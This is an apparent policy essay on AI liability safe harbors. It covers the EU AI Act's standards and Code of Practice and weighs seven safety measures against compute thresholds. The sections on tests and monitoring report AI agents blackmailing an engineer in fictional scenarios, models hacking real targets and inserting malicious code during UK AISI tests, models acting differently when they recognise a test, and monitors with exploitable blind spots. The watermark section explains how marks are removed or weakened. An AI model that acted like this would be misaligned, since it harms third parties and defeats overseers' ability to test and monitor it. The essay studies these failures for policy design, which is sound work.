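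These rules protect against lock-in more strongly than anything in HIPAA's list of identifiers or the blanket encryption exemptions. But a method can be worse than its rivals without being obsolete. If an IVO's test finds 60% of dangerous flaws and a new one finds 90%, the older test may still be good enough for the IVO to keep its license. Revocation is also so severe that officials may wait until a method has clearly failed. EPA's deadlines for retiring old contaminated-land standards were more practical, because consultants could switch to the new version and keep working.

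Officials would also need evidence about which tests work. They could get it by giving each IVO several models with planted flaws and counting how many of the flaws it finds. This would reveal both lenient verifiers and weak methods before an accident, much as repeat measurements in Gujarat exposed false pollution reports. The FRONTIER Act lets the government order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, but it does not require such a test.

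## The EU AI Act: presumed compliance through standards and a code of practice

The European Union's AI Act rewards companies for following a standard written by private bodies, whereas Ohio's bill would reward AI developers for passing a private body's assessment. The act, in force since August 1, 2024, uses a method that the EU has applied to products such as toys and machinery since the 1980s. Under this method, the law sets broad requirements, such as that a product be secure, and standards bodies work out the technical details.

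### How a private standard gains legal effect

A standard becomes a "harmonised standard" with legal effect in four steps:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks CEN and CENELEC to write it. These are private associations of national standards bodies.
2. A technical committee drafts the text. For AI, this is Joint Technical Committee 21.
3. The national bodies comment and vote on the draft, a stage called the enquiry. They normally hold a final vote before CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
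4. The Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the listing creates the presumption of conformity. Regulators must then presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. A company that uses another method must itself show that it meets the law.

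Article 40 of the AI Act applies this rule to general-purpose AI models and to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement. Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows a harmonised standard on quality management. A regulator would presume that the company's management procedures comply with the act, but not that the software ranks people accurately.

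### The standards are late

The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by April 2025. On July 30, 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard that supports the act. The table also covers a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and two other drafts from the catalog entries *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282*.

| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
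| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry began May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry began May 2026, publication forecast for January 2027 |
| Logging (automatic records of what a system does) | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry began May 2026, publication forecast for May 2027 |

The cybersecurity draft reached the enquiry about eight months late, and the logging draft more than fifteen months late. Even EN 18286 did not create a presumption of compliance when it was published. Its catalog entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still marked it "Not Harmonized" after its formal approval in June. The European Commission reviews a standard only after publication, according to its *General FAQ*.

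In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on delayed drafts that win approval at the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. When they skip the vote, the committee waits until the next version of the standard to address comments from the enquiry. The first version could therefore give companies legal protection for a method whose weaknesses commenters have already pointed out.

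### The Digital Omnibus delay

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Omnibus lists among its reasons the delayed standards, without which companies would have faced much higher costs, and delays in setting up national authorities. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their main contact point for enforcement, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

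The act always let companies prove compliance in other ways, so they never had to wait for standards. But legislators considered the duty to comply too expensive without the safe harbor that standards provide, so the late standards helped delay the duty itself. This gives companies that help draft standards a possible reason to work slowly, although there is no evidence that any of them did. Article 41 lets the Commission get around slow drafting by writing "common specifications" itself under certain conditions, and following these also creates a presumption of compliance.

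The delay also makes an exemption in the act more valuable. A company that starts selling a high-risk system before the new dates can generally keep selling the same design without meeting the requirements. If it changes the design significantly, it must meet all of them. Suppose a company starts selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 and a year later finds a redesign that would make it less discriminatory. If it adopted the redesign, it would lose its exemption. American law discourages improvements to approved medical devices in a similar way.

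### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began to apply on August 2, 2025. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning dangers large enough to affect the whole EU. The act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

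None of the standards in the table covers these duties. Developers can instead rely on the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

| | Harmonised standard | Code of Practice |
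|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | A CEN and CENELEC committee | Independent experts appointed by the Commission |
| Official check | The Commission lists it in the Official Journal | The Commission publishes an assessment of whether it is adequate |
| Effect of following it | Presumption of conformity | A way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption |

Suppose the Commission suspects that a developer's tests missed a danger. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard on testing, the Commission would have to rebut the presumption of compliance before finding a violation. A developer that followed the Code could cite that as evidence, but the Commission would have no presumption to rebut. According to the Code, following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

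Signing still has advantages. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance. The act also requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code when it sets a fine. The Code is therefore a weak safe harbor that mainly makes compliance easier to prove and may reduce fines.

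### What signatories promise to do

The safety chapter contains ten commitments.

| Commitment | What the developer must do | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Write, follow and update a safety framework | Process, which the developer designs |
| 2. Risk identification | Consider weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and other possible risks | Named risks |
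| 3. Risk analysis | Evaluate the model, estimate its risks and monitor it after release | Goal, with red-teaming among the suggested methods |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Define levels of risk and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Goal, with levels the developer sets |
| 5. Safety measures | Use safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them | Goal, with filters and refusal training among the examples |
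| 6. Security | Protect the model from theft | Named techniques, with alternatives allowed |
| 7. Model report | Report risks and safeguards to the Commission | Document |
| 8. Responsibility | Assign staff to manage risk and give them resources | Process |
| 9. Incidents | Track and report serious incidents | Process, with deadlines |
| 10. Records | Keep records and publish summaries where necessary | Document |

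Most of the named techniques are in the security commitment. For example, developers promise to encrypt the weights of unreleased models with at least 256-bit security and to store the keys in dedicated hardware. This avoids some weaknesses of the early breach notification laws, which exempted encrypted data even when the encryption was poor or the thief had the key. A developer may use a different security measure if it achieves the same objective.

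The Code's third appendix also requires signatories to use independent evaluators unless a model is similarly safe to another one or they cannot find adequately qualified evaluators. This gives developers a reason to pay for outside tests as well as their own.

For other safety work, the Code mostly requires measures that are "appropriate" and often "at least the state of the art". A technique that everyone accepted in 2025 may therefore stop being enough once a better one becomes established. This protects against lock-in, but it leaves developers with the same uncertainty that California's definition of encryption creates.

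Official guidance can make the open-ended commitments more specific. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the eighth commitment and adds a detailed checklist. That commitment requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. Developers will probably find a checklist easier to follow than a general commitment, but some may do only what is on it.

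### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies had signed the code of practice by August 1, 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, The Standard reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. xAI called the copyright rules overreach and said other parts of the act and the Code would harm innovation. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

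A signature doesn't show that the Code changed what a company does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before the Code existed. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work lined up with the Code. A company could write such an explanation without changing its practices. A better test would compare changes in signatories' safety work after July 2025 with changes in Meta's over the same period.

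### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

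The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests showed the Office expected developers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in the EU.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that the AI Office had asked both companies for more information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use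 models. The Code addresses all three, so a developer that had followed it should have had much of the evidence ready.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the AI Office's powers reach in such cases. The agents escaped during internal tests, but many of the act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the EU market. Signatories have accepted that managing risk includes development before release, but a voluntary promise probably can't give the Commission legal powers beyond those in the act.

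The office's evaluation unit also has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code had recommended 100 staff for the AI safety unit in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within the EU of the pace and resources of enforcement.

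Weak enforcement would reduce the value of following the Code, as it did with the first breach notification laws. A developer with €10 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €300 million. If it puts the chance of that fine at 1%, the expected cost is €3 million, which may be less than the cost of thorough testing. The threat of losing access to the EU market could be a stronger incentive.

### How much the rules steer developers

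Supporters of the Code can argue that it leaves developers free to innovate. According to one of its recitals (introductory statements that guide interpretation), if a developer can show that a more efficient alternative method provides "equal or superior" safety, that method should count as an advance and merit wider adoption. Developers who haven't signed the Code may also use any adequate method.

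The Code can influence companies that never signed it. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that these companies compare their own measures with the Code's and warns that they may receive more requests for information. A developer with an unusual safety method would then have to explain each difference to the regulator that could fine it. Other governments may also copy the Code. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the safety chapter could shape expectations worldwide, and Illinois's SB 3444 would have let developers qualify for immunity partly by agreeing to follow it.

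The Code probably steers developers toward frameworks, risk levels and reports more than toward any one safeguard. A signatory that finds a better safeguard can switch to it, as under NIST's framework, and then describe the change in its next report.

The Omnibus takes a similarly open approach in its ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. The ban, which began to apply on December 2, 2026, exempts a system not intended for this purpose if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The Omnibus suggests measures such as cleaning training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. None of these automatically qualifies a system for the exemption, because the safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably work.

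Harmonised standards could steer companies more strongly, because they create a presumption of compliance and can also save the cost of an outside inspection. EU toy law, for example, lets manufacturers assess their own products if they apply the relevant standards. For a toy with high-risk AI, a manufacturer can do this only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the act's technical requirements for the AI. A manufacturer that met even one requirement through a better method of its own would have to pay for an outside inspection.

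### Who writes the standards

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that private standards bodies would make decisions affecting fundamental rights with little democratic control. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that more than half of the members of the standards bodies' AI committee worked for companies or consultancies. These members could favor tests their employers already use.

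The public also finds the process hard to follow. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act implementation risks* (2024) describes it as often opaque, and standards bodies usually charge for their standards. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to give two nonprofits free access to several harmonised standards, because such standards are part of EU law.

CEN-CENELEC replies that the process is transparent and inclusive because the enquiry is open to all national members and stakeholders. Companies also have much of the expertise that a workable standard needs. But a small charity may not be able to pay someone to attend years of technical meetings, and commenting is less useful if the committee leaves the comments for the next version.

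The Commission's review is a better safeguard, since the Commission can refuse to list a standard that falls short of the act. But a standard can pass the review even if another method would prevent more harm.

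## Which AI safety measures a safe harbor could name, and how well they would hold up

The EU's code of practice leaves most choices of safety technique to developers, who get less legal certainty in return. A legislature that wanted to offer more certainty would have to name a measure. It could ask four questions about each candidate:

- Can an outsider verify that the developer did it?
- Does it reduce harm?
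- Can a developer satisfy the condition without reducing harm?
- How quickly does it go out of date?

A measure can reduce harm when a firm does it well, but a firm that does it badly may still easily qualify for the safe harbor. Good encryption protects the data on a stolen laptop, but a blanket exemption for encrypted data would also cover a hospital where a nurse kept the password with the laptop.

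### Published documentation

A safe harbor could require a developer to publish a model card or a safety framework, as the RISE Act would. Anyone can check that the document exists and covers the required topics, but it is much harder to check that it is accurate or that the safety work it describes was any good.

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a framework, and a report on each new frontier model. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the act "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers have to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks, so a developer could comply by honestly describing weak safety work.

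Without a common standard, companies publish very different amounts. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. The index measures disclosure, so a company could raise its score substantially without making its model any safer.

Outside experts with inside access can check more, but they may not be able to publish what they see. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, though METR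 was unsure how to interpret much of what it saw.

Documentation is the only measure here that would give a legislature published evidence about which safeguards work, which would help it choose a better condition later. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes the dilemma that makes this useful, in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies and acting late may leave the public exposed. A documentation requirement also stays useful over time, provided that developers have to write new documents for each model.

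### Standard safety tests

A fixed test with a pass mark gives developers the most certainty, and a regulator with access to the model can rerun it. But developers may train their models specifically to pass it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic tests in which a model, acting as an agent in a fictional company, could pursue its goal by unethical means such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 invented situations much like those in the tests, with examples of an AI behaving well, and the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

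The last two versions would have passed under a law with a 5% pass mark. But training on situations like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which put the model in other kinds of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

There is also evidence that training a model to do well on safety tests can improve its behavior beyond those tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to raise a model's scores on public safety tests. They worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, and had to raise scores on several tests at once without much loss of general ability. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had not used,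 in long audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents did better than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

The two studies trained on different things, so they don't contradict each other. Both used tests outside the training to distinguish real improvement from a better score. A regulator could do the same by keeping part of its test secret and changing it often. Developers would then know less about what they had to do, as usually happens when a rule is made harder to game.

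Keeping a test secret would not help if a model can tell from the situation that it is being tested. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking skills when some of them acted against real targets. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. AISI knew of no real-world harm. For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. The newer models may behave better in general, or only when they recognize a test.

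Standard tests also go out of date quickly. METR has measured AI progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time. *My picture of the present in AI* describes METR's older set of tasks as mostly saturated, meaning that the best models do so well on it that it no longer measures their limits.

A test's limit on computing power can become outdated even if its questions don't. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising this limit changes an agent's measured ability. Suppose an agent succeeds at a hacking task on 2% of independent attempts. With ten attempts, it succeeds at least once 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and with 100 attempts, 87% of the time. If a statute limited the test to ten attempts, a model could pass even though an attacker who paid for 100 would probably succeed.

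### Red-teaming

Red-teamers can change their attacks when models change, so a requirement to do red-teaming lasts longer than any fixed test. But the quality of red-teaming varies enormously. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses for language models. Most of the inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against their defenses. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

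The inventors had also tested their defenses, and they might have qualified under a safe harbor for "red-teaming". A statute could require a minimum number of hours or an outside team. An outsider can check both requirements, but neither guarantees that the testers are skilled. Planting known flaws in a model to see whether the testers find them, as suggested earlier for IVOs, would reveal more.

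Red-teaming reduces harm only if the developer acts on the results, which the Texas defense does not clearly require. Red-teaming can also cause harm. AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to learn what they could do at worst, according to its *Incident Report*. Cyber Daily reports that some of the tasks were set up wrongly and had no apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more drastic methods. A safe harbor that encouraged more red-teaming should also require secure places to do it. It would do little for independent testers unless it also removed the legal risks they face.

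### Screening of training data

A developer can remove dangerous material, such as detailed biology relevant to weapons, from a model's training data. This appeals most to developers that let anyone download their models, because users who can remove a filter would still find it hard to restore material left out of training.

The evidence for screening training data is encouraging but mixed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that language models trained on screened data resisted substantial efforts to teach them the missing biology. But the models could still use such information when it appeared in a prompt, so screening protects less when a model can search the web. In October 2026, AISI reported that screening was effective for downloadable models that work with proteins and removed little else of value, but that its effects did not necessarily survive further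 training by a user.

Screening also targets only particular knowledge and does not ensure good behavior, since data that passes a safety screen can still make a model misaligned. Developers usually keep their training data secret, so an outsider would have to inspect it under confidentiality or test the finished model for the knowledge the screen was meant to remove. Testing is the better check, because a developer could use a screen that removes very little.

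A statute that named screening might discourage developers from adopting other methods. In 2026, Anthropic described one called modular pretraining, which confines dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that the developer can switch off. The developer could then give a vaccine laboratory a version with the knowledge and release a version without it to the public. A statute that instead required the released model to lack this knowledge would cover both methods.

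### Monitoring of deployed systems

Monitoring caught the AISI incident without anyone having to predict what the models would do. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and traced them to the agents.

The value of monitoring depends heavily on how many alerts people can review. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor that flags 90% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones will produce about 1,009 alerts, nine of them real. If the staff can check only 200 alerts chosen at random, they will catch about two of the ten harmful actions. The company can still truthfully claim that its monitor detects 90% of harmful behavior, and a safe harbor for "monitoring" would treat it the same as a company with five times as many reviewers.

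Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but this approach is becoming less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity instead. If a law passed in 2025 had named reading written reasoning as its technique, it would already have favored the weaker method.

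Outside evaluators need access inside a company to verify its monitoring. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing figures on how well it oversees its agents, and says it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Evaluators could feed the monitor records of known bad behavior and check whether it flags them. SLEIGHT-Bench is a collection of such records that exploit the blind spots of current monitors.

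### Content watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies text, images or sound as the work of an AI system. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers to put one in images, video and audio, but not in text.

Text watermarks are possible, and their statistics show both why they work and how they fail. In a method from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), the model uses each word to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" and a "red" part, then favors green words for the next position. Readers notice nothing, but someone who knows the rule can count the green words. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green and a passage of T words contains G green ones, the detector calculates:

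z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, a person would use about 100 green words in a 200-word passage. A watermarked passage with 140 green words has a z-score of 5.7, which ordinary writing would reach less than once in ten million passages. If another AI system rephrases the passage and the count falls to 110, the z-score drops to 1.4. About 9% of human passages would score at least that high, so the score is too weak to show that the passage came from a watermarked model.

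Image watermarks have a similar weakness. Kassis and Hengartner (2025) built *UnMarker*, a removal tool that needs no knowledge of the particular watermark. It reduced the best detection rate to 43%, even among designs meant to resist removal.

A regulator can easily verify a watermark by generating an image and running the detector. But a developer meets the safe harbor's condition by adding the mark, even if someone later removes it and uses the image to cause harm. People who make deceptive images have the strongest reason to remove the mark. Widespread marking could even help them if the public came to assume that unmarked images were real.

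### Alignment training

Alignment training shapes a model's behavior by rewarding or demonstrating good conduct. If it worked reliably, it would prevent more kinds of harm than any other measure on this list, because a well-behaved model would cause less harm even in situations that no test or filter covered.

Alignment training does not work reliably yet. Lindsey writes that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. AISI had expected it to work better, and did not clearly tell the models in its July test to leave real people alone. Cyber Daily quotes its explanation that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training.

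Some training methods generalize better than others. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on examples of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. These examples looked nothing like the tests of blackmail and sabotage, but they improved scores on those tests as much as the largest set of test-like examples, which was 28 times as large. They also gave the best result on a broader assessment of misbehavior.

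If a legislature named this technique, a short description of it would leave out the step that mattered. The researchers had a Claude model rewrite each answer to follow the company's constitution more closely. When they skipped this step, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Both versions are "training on ethical advice", and an outsider who saw only that description could not tell them apart.

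The safety training models need also changes as people use them in new ways. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude 4's misbehavior largely to a gap in its safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat conversations. That had been enough for a chatbot, but not for an agent that could send emails and run programs. A safe harbor that named this training method would have become outdated within a few years, even if no one had found a flaw in how the method handled chat.

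### The seven measures compared

The entries below are judgments based on the evidence above. Those about harm are the least certain, because researchers have mostly measured how models behave in tests rather than injuries or losses.

| Measure | Can an outsider verify it? | Does it reduce harm? | Can a developer satisfy it without reducing harm? | How fast does it age? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published documentation | Its existence, yes; its accuracy, rarely | Indirectly | Very easily | Slowly, if each model needs a new report |
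| Standard safety tests | Yes, by rerunning them | Only if a bad result changes the product | Yes, by training for the test | Fast |
| Red-teaming | The hours, but not the skill | Yes, if the developer fixes what testers find | Yes, with weak attacks | Slowly |
| Screening of training data | With access to the data or model | Yes, for a few specific dangers | Yes, with a screen that removes little | At a moderate pace |
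| Monitoring of deployed systems | From inside the company | Yes, if staff respond in time | Yes, with too few reviewers | Fast for written reasoning, slowly for network activity |
| Content watermarks | Yes, with the detector | A little, against casual deception | Yes, because users can remove them | Fast |
| Alignment training | Hardly | Potentially the most, but unreliably | Yes, with poor training data | Fast |

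The measures that outsiders can check most easily tend to do the least to prevent harm, though standard tests are a partial exception if a regulator keeps updating them. Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled this problem, which gives a legislature a reason to keep any liability relief small.

### The compute threshold, a proxy that aged quickly

A law that rewards or requires any of these measures must first define which developers it covers. SB 53, Illinois's SB 3444 and the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026 all use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Legislators are worried about dangerous abilities, but nobody can measure those before a model exists, so they use computation as a proxy because a developer can count operations in advance.

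Orrick warned in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that SB 53's reach could widen as more models cross the threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028.

Developers instead learned to train more capable models with less compute. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic employee clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply points out that the company's strongest models could still be above 10²⁶, because the claim covers only "most" models.

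The National Law Review explains that SB 53 applies to any company that has trained a model above the threshold, but that the company owes a transparency report only for new or substantially modified frontier models. A covered company could therefore publish a report on its largest model and owe none on a separately trained model that is nearly as capable but falls below the threshold.

Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. Matching a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 10²⁶ in 2027 and about 3 × 10²⁵ in 2028. The law would stop covering an equally dangerous model within about a year. Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but it would affect more companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports Sacks's objection that a threshold of 10²⁵ could burden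 smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage.

The California Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, though only the legislature can change them. The review must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Computation is hard for outsiders to verify. Kaplan says that public estimates of the computation used for Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders may have thought the law covered models that it did not.

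Other proxies have gaps too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computation, but as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. A developer could therefore stay within a loss limit while making its model much more capable. Revenue thresholds, which several of the laws also use, are less affected by technical change, but they miss a small company with a dangerous model.

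Lists of dangers also need revision. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that Representative Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act in November, four months after the bill was introduced. The update adds catastrophic risk from AI systems that build their own successors to the bill's list of dangers.

### When naming an imperfect measure still helps

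A legislature could reasonably name a mediocre measure if many developers would otherwise do nothing. In the earlier example, a firm causes $10 million of expected harm a year if it does nothing, $5 million if it uses technique A and $3 million if it uses technique B. If a share s of firms does nothing and the rest use B, the average harm is 10s + 3(1 − s) million dollars. A safe harbor that moves every firm to A makes the average $5 million, which is an improvement if s is more than two-sevenths, or about 29%.

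This arithmetic holds only if the safe harbor persuades the firms that do nothing. They may be the hardest to persuade, because a firm that expects never to pay damages gains little from protection against them. A direct requirement would reach these firms more reliably. In November 2026, California officials recommended this approach in a report that the governor's office summarized in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. These standards need not reduce anyone's liability, so a careful developer would still have a reason to exceed them.

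If a legislature does prefer a safe harbor, documentation is a good measure to name for smaller developers. It is cheap, and writing a model card does not stop a company from using a better safety technique. For the largest developers, such a safe harbor would mostly reward what they already have to do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

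Basic monitoring also suits this role, since a small company that deploys agents without keeping logs may never learn what they did. Screening suits it too when developers release downloadable models with biological uses, because they cannot withdraw a model after its release. A simple standard test could catch the most carelessly built products, as long as passing it brought only modest relief. Watermarks on images might prevent some casual deception at little cost, though they would justify relief only from claims about unmarked content.

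Red-teaming is less suitable for a safe harbor, because a company with no experience of it can buy a weak version and learn little. Alignment training is the least suitable, because almost every serious developer already does some. Naming it in general terms would therefore not raise minimum standards, and naming a particular method would give developers a legal reason to keep using it after they had found a better one.
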